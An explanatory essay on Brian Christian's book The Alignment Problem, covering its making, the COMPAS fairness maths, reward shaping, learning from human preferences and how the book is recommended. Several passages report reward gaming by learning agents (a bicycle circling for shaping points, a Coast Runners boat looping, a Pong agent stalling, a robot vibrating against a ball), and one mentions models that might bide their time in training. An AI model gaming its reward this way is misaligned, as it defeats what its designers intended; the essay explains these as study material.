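# Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem as an introduction to AI alignment

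## What the book is and how it was made

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a popular science book by the American writer Brian Christian. W. W. Norton published it on 6 October 2020. It covers machine learning, in which computer systems learn from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules, and the work of researchers trying to make such systems do what people want.

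Christian was a writer with a technical education when he wrote *The Alignment Problem*, and he became a machine learning researcher only afterwards. He studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and then took a master's in creative writing at the University of Washington. Sudermann (2025) recounts in *Thinking outside the bot* that his first book, *The Most Human Human* (2011), began there as a poem. It was about chatbots and conversation. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, was about everyday decisions. He held visiting posts at the University of California, Berkeley, during part of his work on *The Alignment Problem*. When Wood (2024) asked him, for the Oxford alumni profile *Brian Christian*, why he had gone back to being a student at 39, he spoke of "unfinished business" from the book. His page *Research* lists an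 Oxford doctorate (2023–2026) and a research fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence from 2026.

### The basic ideas

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, rather than something that only resembles it. In a passage from the introduction reprinted in SuperSummary's study guide, *The Alignment Problem*, Christian compares us to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures up an obedient force, gives it careless instructions and then cannot stop it. The danger is that we get "precisely what we asked for". In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) made for the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Christian credits the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell with first using the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014. Russell took it from economists, who in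 the 1980s were asking how to align the incentives of two parties to a contract.

A robot that keeps a kitchen floor clean has to recognise dirt. Writing rules for what dirt looks like soon becomes hopeless, because crumbs, spilt milk and patterned tiles all look different as the light changes. Supervised learning uses examples instead of rules. A person collects thousands of photographs of floors and labels each one "clean" or "dirty". The program predicts a label, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the person's label and adjusts the program slightly to bring the next prediction closer. After enough rounds, the program can usually label photographs that weren't in the collection.

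In most modern systems, training adjusts a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and, in the oldest design, sends a signal onward only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a unit receives the darkness of three patches of floor, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with weights of 2, 1 and 1. The total is 2.1, so with a threshold of 1.5 the unit sends its signal. Units in the next layer combine it with other signals, and the last layer outputs "dirty". Warren McCulloch, a neurologist, and Walter Pitts, a homeless teenager with a gift for logic, devised this on–off version in the early 1940s. Later designs give graded outputs, but they all keep some kink or bend in the response, because a stack of purely linear units can do no more than a single linear unit. Training uses the chain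 rule of calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight. Christian gave Wiblin rough figures of 60 million connections for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and 175 billion for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 eight years later.

The robot also has to move around to remove the dirt it recognises. Each move changes what its camera picks up next, so nobody can mark each movement right or wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore uses points instead of correct answers. A reward function assigns points to what the robot does or brings about, and training favours the behaviour that earns the most points over time. If the points come only after a long run of moves, the training procedure also has to determine which moves deserve the credit.

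Almost everything then depends on the reward function, as the true story behind the kitchen floor example shows. Griffiths's young daughter swept up some rubbish with a toy brush and pan and put it in the bin. When he praised her sweeping, she tipped the rubbish back onto the floor and swept it up again for more praise. A robot that earned a point per sweep could repeat the same loop indefinitely. Griffiths's mistake, as Christian explained it to Wiblin, was to reward the action when he cared about the state of the kitchen. Sweeping had seemed a good stand-in for a clean floor until she tried to get as much praise for it as possible. If every clean-up earns a point and every new mess loses one, the loop earns nothing overall.

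### Two alarms, one project

Christian began working on the book full time in the summer and autumn of 2016. Two recent books had defined the public argument about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines much more capable than people could put humanity's future at risk. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, had warned in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about scoring systems that were already treating job applicants, borrowers and defendants unfairly. Christian saw both books as alarms, one about the long term and one about the present, and he wanted to write about the people responding to them. He also thought much of the discussion went on without anyone explaining how machine learning works, so the book would also have to be a crash course in the subject.

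The timing helped. In the same few months, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several colleagues. The news organisation ProPublica also published its investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Christian recalled that researchers at the big machine learning conference of 2016 got puzzled looks when they said they worked on safety; a year later the same conference had a day-long workshop on it.

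Christian suspected that Bostrom's worry and O'Neil's belonged to one project, because a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion both raise the question of whether a learned system does what we want. By his recollection, about half of the people he tried this idea on agreed and half disagreed. This was not a survey, but it does show that the book's organising idea was contentious among the people it describes. Amodei was an early supporter and thought people underappreciated how closely the two sets of problems were related technically.

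*Concrete Problems* found common ground by setting aside the disputed longer-term concerns, which suggests how such a union could work and what it would leave out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks to human survival, notes that *Concrete Problems* does not directly discuss existential risk. Amodei and colleagues mention longer-term concerns, then observe that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), which came out while Christian's book was in production, gives a different reason to distrust the division, which is that the usual labels conflate how advanced a technology is with how far off its effects are. Both are matters of degree, and ordinary present-day systems may have effects that last for decades.

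Christian's broad definition of alignment also makes the hunch that this is a single project easier to defend. When he summarised the alignment problem for Wood, he spoke of machines behaving in accordance with human norms and values, which covers much more than their builders' intentions. A risk score can predict rearrest, exactly as its vendor intended, and still violate a norm of fairness. That score is aligned under the narrower definition, but may well not be under Christian's.

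By 2021 he thought the view had aged well, and he reported seeing more papers with authors from both camps. Later studies support him on the fields' shared concerns, but much less on their collaboration. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) maps 3,555 papers and finds that AI ethics and AI safety are both concerned with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance, although ethics researchers have mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harm while safety researchers try to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It finds that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that much of the contact between the fields came through a few authors. Someone who expects a single movement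 after reading the book will find two fields that share interests but publish few papers together.

### Interviews and dates

Christian told Polhemus (2020), for *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that the research took four years and about a hundred interviews with machine learning researchers. He went to Oxford many times to see people there. He also worked in archives, where he came across the family drama behind the names McCulloch and Pitts. He told Wiblin that he "wasn't that motivated to interview" people who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away.

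Christian sent the text to his editor in October 2019. The project was running about 18 months late, and he never wrote a planned tenth chapter on systems that serve several people who want different things. Copy-editing followed in January 2020, typesetting in March and manufacture by June. After typesetting, Christian could only replace text with new text that fit the same space. The book is dated October 2020 but therefore describes its field roughly as it stood a year earlier.

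### Stories in place of argument

The first of the book's three parts covers harms that newspaper readers will partly recognise, such as racial bias in risk scores, hiring software that favours men, and medical models that learn the wrong lesson. Christian deliberately put these first, as what he called an on-ramp for people who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, "let alone AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Once readers have accepted that a badly trained program can help put someone in jail, he gradually moves on to the near future, where they can expect similar problems "but worse".

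He also chose to avoid debate. He planned to tell a series of stories and let readers reach the conclusion themselves, "by osmosis", because researchers' work gave him more than enough material for a book and he thought people who weren't worried wouldn't read it anyway. He also thought the field could retire some of its old thought experiments, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, now that it had real failures to point to. Many of his intended readers needed something other than a debate. He told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he hoped to give judges, doctors and policymakers "a kind of machine-learning 101".

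There is some evidence that starting with harms close to home works. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argues that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. But a short message is very different from a 500-page book, and raising concern about AI in general is easier than leading a reader from parole scores to the loss of human control. In a 2025 University of Zurich study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present threats. Christian could therefore probably have been blunter about catastrophe without making present harms, O'Neil's half of the subject, look petty.

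The stories cannot show which steps the conclusion depends on. To get from a flawed risk score to a catastrophe, one has to believe that AI systems will become far more capable than today's, that their goals will still be wrong when they do, and that people will fail to notice or correct this in time. The stories are very good evidence that goals come out wrong, but they offer much less support for the other two points. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a report for readers who already know machine learning, states the claim that highly capable AI will probably pursue goals people would find very undesirable, then sets out the main arguments for it by walking through an imagined training process. This is drier, but it makes it easier for a doubter to see which steps to dispute. In a review full of admiration for Christian's storytelling, the alignment researcher Rohin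 Shah (2020) remarks that the links between the chapters on reward and the field's current worries "aren't always explicit", though a reader with background knowledge that newcomers lack can make them.

Peter McCluskey began with a different objection, but the book won him over. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, an April 2021 blog post, he recalls being sceptical of the focus on present-day AI because he thought most writers with that focus miss how large a catastrophe could follow from AIs smart enough to subjugate us. He found that Christian does not pander to short-sighted concerns and nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are a small part of a larger problem. McCluskey's remaining complaints are minor. He suspects that starting a system on easy training data is mostly a crutch for weak systems, and he dislikes a proposed regulation that would let users see and alter the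 models companies keep of their preferences, because Facebook would have to simplify its system to comply.

This is good evidence that the nudge works, but McCluskey already believed in the threat. Christian wrote for people who had never heard of it, and a reader who supplies the missing premises from memory may not notice that they are missing. McCluskey did notice that it is hard to tell from the book how serious Christian thinks the threat is. Five months after publication, Christian told Wiblin that he was "more hopeful than not". He expected progress to be gradual and to come from methods much like the present ones, and he thought researchers were more or less up to the task of aligning current systems. He also said he would rest easier if several hundred people were working on the more frightening possibility, that AI advances very suddenly and current methods cannot make it safe.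 The institute he and Wiblin had in mind employed 20 or 30 people.

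## What the book teaches, with three worked examples

The book has nine chapters in three parts. Prophecy is about systems that predict, Agency is about systems that act, and Normativity is about getting either kind to do what people want.

Prophecy begins with "Representation", which covers what goes wrong when the training examples don't resemble the people a system will be used on. Christian follows neural networks from an early design called the perceptron to AlexNet, then to a commercial photo-captioning program that labelled black people as gorillas. "Fairness" is about whether a score can treat two groups equally, and its main case is COMPAS. "Transparency" is about finding out what a model has learned before anyone relies on it. One model built from hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk and recommended sending them home. Asthmatics in the records did die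 less often, but only because doctors put them straight into intensive care.

Agency starts with "Reinforcement", which covers how an agent can learn when the reward comes long after the moves that earned it. One method, temporal difference learning, uses changes in the agent's own forecast. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, they can learn from the change without waiting for Friday. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that one of his favourite stories in science is the discovery that the brain's dopamine system seems to work this way. "Shaping" is about guiding a learner towards a reward it would hardly ever reach by chance. The psychologist B. F. Skinner waited for a pigeon to swipe at a bowling ball, but it never did. He then got it bowling within minutes by first rewarding it for looking at the ball. In "Curiosity", a program that beat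 people at most of the Atari games it played scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long run of correct moves. It got through most of the game once researchers gave it points for seeing new images. A similar bonus left another agent stuck in front of a television in a maze, because the screen kept showing it something new.

Normativity opens with "Imitation". In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau's car steered itself for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie after learning from human driving. A car that learns by copying has no example of how to recover from a small mistake, because the mistake puts it at an angle no human driver would have got into. "Inference" is about working out what people want from what they do or choose. "Uncertainty" is about acting cautiously when a system may be wrong about the world or its goal. In 2018 an Uber self-driving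 car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and recalculated her path from scratch each time, whereas a human driver that unsure would have braked.

Christian explains these cases in words. The mathematics behind three of them is short.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, and anyone above a chosen cutoff counts as high risk. ProPublica looked at defendants who did not go on to reoffend, and found that the black defendants among them were nearly twice as likely as the white ones to have had a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how with one equation:

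FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating. FPR, the false positive rate, which ProPublica measured, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating.

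Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating (60% are reoffenders) | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 200 | 120 |
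| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect score that correctly flags any reoffenders can't have both equal PPV (which Chouldechova calls predictive parity) and equal false positive and false negative rates (error rate balance).

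Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 people whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. About 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also rated a smaller share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders as low-risk. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but the imbalance remains at a cutoff of 7.

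The conflict arises even without a cutoff. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a score is calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score in each group then equals the group's reoffending rate, p. Suppose also that non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that reoffenders have the same average, y. Each group must then satisfy (1 − p)x + py = p. If the groups have different reoffending rates, both can satisfy this only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

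So someone has to choose. One could keep PPV equal and equalise only the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have to rate about 70% of black reoffenders as low-risk. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race, which many people would also call unfair. The base rates are also uncertain, because they include only the reoffending that the authorities recorded. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch one group more often than another, comparing error rates may be misleading.

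### Why the bicycle rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent that earns points only at the goal may never reach it by chance, so they added points for riding towards it. They took none away for riding back, so the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

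A set of course slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, puts simple numbers on the problem. Each move costs 1 point, each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal pays 100. Imagine a loop of four moves, from A to B to C to D and back to A, with C closest to the goal. The two moves towards the goal earn 2 points each, and the two moves away lose 1 each:

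2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2

Each lap brings a net gain of 2 points, so fifty laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling after that.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general repair. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising the position is. A move from s to s′ then earns this bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

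F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a point is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, a point is worth the same whenever it comes. Let Φ be 0 at A, 3 at B and D, and 6 at C. The bonuses round the loop are now +3, +3, −3 and −3, which add up to zero, so the total for a lap is −4 points, the same as with no bonuses. Any other potentials would give the same result, because each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

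Because of the same cancellation, every ride from the start to the goal collects the same total bonus, Φ(goal) − Φ(start), whatever the route. The bonus therefore can't make a worse route beat a better one, but it does give the learner feedback long before it reaches the goal. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus may change which behaviour is best. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives the example of a football robot that earns points for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

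Christian's lesson from the toy brush and pan, to reward states and not actions, is less strict than the theorem. A bicycle that earned 3 points for every moment near the goal could score very well by staying there. Under the formula, with γ = 1, standing still earns no bonus, because only a change of position counts.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero wherever a run can end, including where a time limit cuts it off. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that a later move would have cancelled. Even a bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged may not help the agent find it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of every square. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates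 for all actions were 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

Designers kept making the same mistake as in the bicycle example. In the video game *Coast Runners*, another of Christian's cases, an agent was supposed to finish a boat race as fast as possible. DeepMind (2020) explains that a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that the agent could copy human players, who nearly all try to finish the race, or that people could judge how well it was doing. Most of its remedies, like these two, avoid the need to write a better bonus by hand. The last part of Christian's book is largely about such remedies.

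### Teaching a backflip by choosing between clips

Most people can recognise a backflip, but few can do one, and hardly anyone could write a formula that awards points for one in terms of joint angles and forces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed people only to recognise one. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The person could also declare a tie or say the clips couldn't be compared.

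A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign points that agreed with these choices. Reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn as many points as possible. The robot's new behaviour supplied new clips, and the process repeated.

To learn from a choice, the reward model has to turn its points into a prediction of what the person will pick. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total points it gives to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

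P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, P is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters, as with chess ratings. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a less probable choice brings a larger penalty. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

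The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, or under four seconds per comparison. Christian gave Wiblin nearly the same figures. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but in most of their other experiments they used contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task. With 700 comparisons, mostly from contractors, agents learned a set of standard simulated robotics tasks nearly as well as agents that received the true reward.

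The reward model is still a stand-in for what people want, and an agent can exploit it. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this, because people could rank odd behaviour lower as it appeared. The form of the reward model matters too. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment in isolation failed at this, because judging a double backflip requires counting rotations. By then researchers had also applied preference learning to language models.

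Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead of choices and looks for the reward function that the demonstrated behaviour serves. Christian's example is a Stanford helicopter that learned stunts from a human pilot's attempts. Even from botched attempts, the program could infer which stunt the pilot intended and then fly it better than he had. This approach needs someone who can at least attempt the task, so Christiano and colleagues used comparisons for robots with bodies very unlike ours.

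Even a perfect pilot's demonstrations also fit many reward functions, because the shaping theorem shows that adding a potential-based bonus to a reward function doesn't change the best behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any flying. The method needs further assumptions to choose among reward functions, and the usual one, that people act in line with what they want, is often false. Christian mentioned someone with an alcohol addiction whose apps had detected that pictures of alcohol held that person's attention. A program that treated this attention as a sign of what the person wanted would show more of those pictures.

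In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others developed at Berkeley, the system treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. It also takes into account the situations the designer probably had in mind. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every dry tile, and its designer tested it only in kitchens without pets. In a new home, it finds a dog's water bowl. Taken literally, the reward function favours emptying the bowl. But the designer would have written the same function whether or not water bowls mattered, so the robot has a reason to leave the bowl alone or ask.

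This kind of uncertainty can also make a system easier to switch off, because the system can treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that it has the wrong goal. Christian was very excited by this idea at first, but later saw that a system can defer to people too much or too little. A driver who reaches for a drink may knock the button that turns off the autopilot, and the car would probably be right to keep steering. But a car that too readily concludes that its driver pressed the button by accident would be dangerous.

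### After the last chapter

Someone who has finished the book should be able to recognize a badly chosen objective in practice. For example, if a courier company paid its couriers for each doorbell they rang, the reader would expect them to ring many doorbells and leave some parcels undelivered. The reader could also name several kinds of remedy, such as better reward shaping, imitation, learning from comparisons or demonstrations, and systems that remain uncertain about their goals.

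They could not yet derive or implement any of these. They could not, for example, prove the shaping theorem or calculate how a reward model's weights change after a person picks a clip. Building the backflip experiment would be harder still. The researchers usually trained three reward models and averaged them, held back part of the data to check each one, and kept adjusting a setting to keep the error on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

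## Who recommends the book, and to whom

### The 2021 interview

Wiblin recommends the book at the start and end of the almost three-hour podcast episode that he and Harris released in March 2021. The episode spends about 95 minutes going through the book chapter by chapter, starting with its second part. Wiblin had prepared questions about the first part but dropped them for lack of time. He thought listeners would know that material from the news.

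Listeners therefore miss Christian's gradual introduction to the subject, which makes the interview harder for beginners than the book. The basic vocabulary comes up only after two hours and forty minutes, when Wiblin admits that he finds the terms very confusing. A newcomer might benefit from listening to that seven-minute discussion first.

Christian orders the terms from broadest to narrowest. AI is the broadest, and machine learning is one approach to it. Reinforcement learning is a type of problem within machine learning, and Q-learning is one way of solving it (the Q stands for quality). In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. Christian's example is an agent that takes action 5 in state 100, gets 3 points and ends up in state 41. If the best action in state 41 has an estimated value of 10, and later points count as much as immediate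 ones, then the new estimate for action 5 in state 100 is about 3 + 10 = 13. The agent adjusts its old estimate towards that number. An Atari game has too many possible screens for a table, so a deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network instead.

Christian also added links to the research throughout the transcript, so the web page is more useful than the audio for someone who wants to read further.

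In a passage on careers lasting less than three minutes, Wiblin asks what fairly young or open-minded people might work on. Christian replies that he hoped the book would be "a signal flare or a beacon" for undergraduates and even high school students. He can imagine someone taking a computer science degree and then a law degree, and going into policy or regulation with a technical grounding. He also expects closer ties with cognitive science and developmental psychology. As an example of what other fields can offer, he cites Julie Shah, an MIT roboticist who works on getting people and robots to share a factory line. She noticed that the military and medicine had a literature on training human teams that nobody in robotics was using.

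Christian offers encouragement more than career advice. He doesn't name a course, an employer or a first project, or say how much mathematics or programming anyone would need. The story about Julie Shah is probably the most useful part, because it gives a psychologist or a military instructor a reason to search their own field for something that machine learning researchers have missed.

### In and out of the podcast compilations

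80,000 Hours kept using the interview for newcomers. In October 2021 it placed the episode fourth in a series called Ten Global Problems, explaining that the team thought Christian would be "a great person to introduce the problem". In September 2023 it put him first in a compilation of ten episodes on AI (80,000 Hours, 2023).

In June 2026 a new compilation replaced the earlier one. It opens with the philosopher Will MacAskill, and Christian is in none of its ten main episodes (80,000 Hours, 2026). MacAskill was still first in late November.

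Nearly all the other interviews were dropped along with Christian's, so the change was probably not a verdict on him. Nine of the ten current interviews date from 2024 or later. The exception is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's, from May 2023, which 80,000 Hours says it kept because it is still among its best explanations of the core risks from power-seeking AI. Cotra argues that a model that wants to help, one that only wants approval and one that is biding its time could all behave the same way in training. Christian spends most of his interview on how the methods work, and he wasn't very worried about deliberate deception. The two episodes were next to each other in 2023 and made a reasonable pair.

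The audience for the compilation has not changed much. 80,000 Hours chose the ten episodes from more than 90 about AI, and offers them especially to people new to the topic, as a way to "get up to speed in 32 hours". But the compilation now covers much more than alignment, including economic growth, the concentration of political power, relations between the United States and China, biological weapons and whether AI could be conscious. Perhaps three of the ten episodes are mainly about whether AI systems will do what people want. 80,000 Hours also promises to cover how modern AI systems work, but judging by the chapter lists, no episode goes through the main methods of machine learning one by one, as the old interview with Christian does. Newcomers who want that can still listen to the interview on the website.

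### What different readers got out of the book

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, had finished seven books more or less about AI. When another member asked which to give someone who would read only one, the reader chose *The Alignment Problem*. It had less detail than Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the reader found it much easier to digest and thought that well worth the loss of detail. For people who already knew the basic ideas, the reader thought either of the other two would be fine.

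The member who asked wanted a book that laid out every step of the argument that AI might be dangerous, so that they could pick out the step they doubted. They also wanted everyday examples to use on friends. Christian's book is very good for the examples but much weaker on the argument, so it only half fits the request. The member also complained that perhaps half of what they had read in books of this kind covered the same few things, such as what a neural network is and why AlexNet was impressive. They compared it to taking only first-year courses. If that is right, a newcomer should probably read one such book and then move on to something harder.

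Christian writes for the general public, but he told Wiblin that computer scientists are among his most enthusiastic readers. Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who wished for clearer links between the chapters, is a good example. He already knew most of the book's ideas, and often who had come up with them, but he enjoyed learning how they had done it. He compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read. Because Shah is a specialist, his praise is strong evidence that Christian covered the right work, but not much evidence that a beginner can follow it.

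Another reviewer, who works in machine learning and wrote for the forum LessWrong, came to the book "with an ax to grind". They had heard too many weak arguments about superintelligence and expected more, so they searched every page for errors. They kept finding omissions that Christian then dealt with a few pages later. They thought the chapter on shaping overlooked how much people manage one another by setting an example, for instance, but then found a whole chapter on imitation. Someone else who had reviewed the book replied that they had made a lot of notes on the case in favour of COMPAS before discovering that Christian made it too.

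The hostile reviewer ended up calling the book fantastic. They described the chapter on transparency as the best machine learning textbook they had read in a long time, which they found odd because it contains no equations or code. They recommended the book to activists who want to understand policy and to aspiring engineers who want to catch up on the field. The recommendation to activists seems right, but the one to engineers is probably too generous, because this reviewer could supply the missing equations from their own work and an aspiring engineer can't yet.

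Tufte (2026) is closer to the reader Christian had in mind, and read the book in March 2026, when much of it was more than six years old. Tufte had picked up bits of the subject from YouTube and conversations, including the term "epsilon-greedy". (An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but occasionally, say one time in ten, it picks at random in case something else is better.) These ideas had been disconnected until the book showed where they came from and what problems people had wanted them to solve. It organised Tufte's opinions more than it changed them. This modest benefit may be common now that so many people meet the vocabulary before any explanation of it.

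Tufte gave the book five stars but thought it undersells the risk. In Tufte's view, Christian doesn't do enough to confront the large difference between a simple agent that exploits a loophole in Tetris and a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal with great competence. Christian comes closest in a passage McCluskey picked out, where he reports that "a growing chorus within the AI community" believes the world could literally end this way. Tufte would still put the book on a short list to read before working seriously on alignment, for its picture of the problem rather than its answers.

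The book also has admirers well outside AI safety. Christian's web page for the book quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who was grateful for a "balanced and hype-free perspective", and Cathy O'Neil, who thought it surveyed the AI fairness community masterfully. Authors choose which reviews to quote on their own sites, but O'Neil's praise still carries some weight because she had written one of the two warnings that Christian set out to join together. Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, recommends the book on Harvard's news site, in an entry that praises how it explains technical ideas through stories.

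### Reading lists

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles, lists the book among its introductions for people with no prior knowledge. It describes the book as an overview "from the perspective of a machine learning researcher" and recommends it to anyone with some interest in machine learning. Christian only became a researcher later, but the description fits the book's contents reasonably well. The list also includes books for readers with other interests. Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) is about how AI might become powerful enough to kill billions of people and how to prevent that. Russell's *Human Compatible* concentrates on the solutions his own laboratory favours, and Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) is partly a portrait of the people who worry about these dangers.

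By October 2025 the site's editors had put a new book at the top of the answer, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The entry on Christian's book in that version, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, is unchanged. Another site, AISafety.com, puts the book tenth out of eleven in its list *Media channels*, updated in March 2026. The description there is almost the same, including the mention of a machine learning researcher. Three entries with nearly identical wording are probably one person's opinion that others have reused. They show that nobody has thought the book bad enough to remove, but they aren't evidence that anyone reread it in 2026 and found that it held up.

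AISafety.com lists Christian's book on *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, its page for people who want to follow AI safety. According to the page, it exists partly because many newcomers ask for a particular format, such as books or videos. A separate page for people who want to work on AI safety, *Self study*, collects curricula and reading lists, including a guide to research engineering with concrete objectives for each level and a maths-heavy reading list for a single theoretical research programme.

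80,000 Hours now recommends other reading. Its May 2025 list, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, leaves out Christian's book and includes no other general introduction to machine learning. Most of the eleven are essays, reports and forecasts about how fast AI will advance and what it might do to the world. The book's age alone can't explain its omission, because the list includes Holden Karnofsky's 2021 series *The Most Important Century*, parts of which 80,000 Hours admits are out of date.

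The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2023), one of the eleven, would make a particularly good companion to Christian's book. Carlsmith argues that future AI systems might have a motive to disempower people and might be capable of doing it. Christian's stories leave out these steps.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a long career guide for would-be researchers, never mentions Christian or his book. For learning about safety, it suggests Rob Miles's YouTube videos, the interview podcast AXRP and several courses, such as ARENA, which prepares people for hands-on research and engineering. Its top recommendations, listed at the end, are an alignment curriculum, the ten-episode podcast compilation and a step-by-step careers guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. Christian's episode came first in that compilation until June 2026, so the guide may still have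 led people to him for a while.

The same guide says of mathematics that the exercises, not the explanations, are generally the most useful part of a textbook or online course. That may be why it has no place for a popular book like Christian's, which is all explanation. Similarly, a recent plan on the Effective Altruism Forum for moving into AI risk within months starts with the eleven readings and a course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety.

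### How people enter the field

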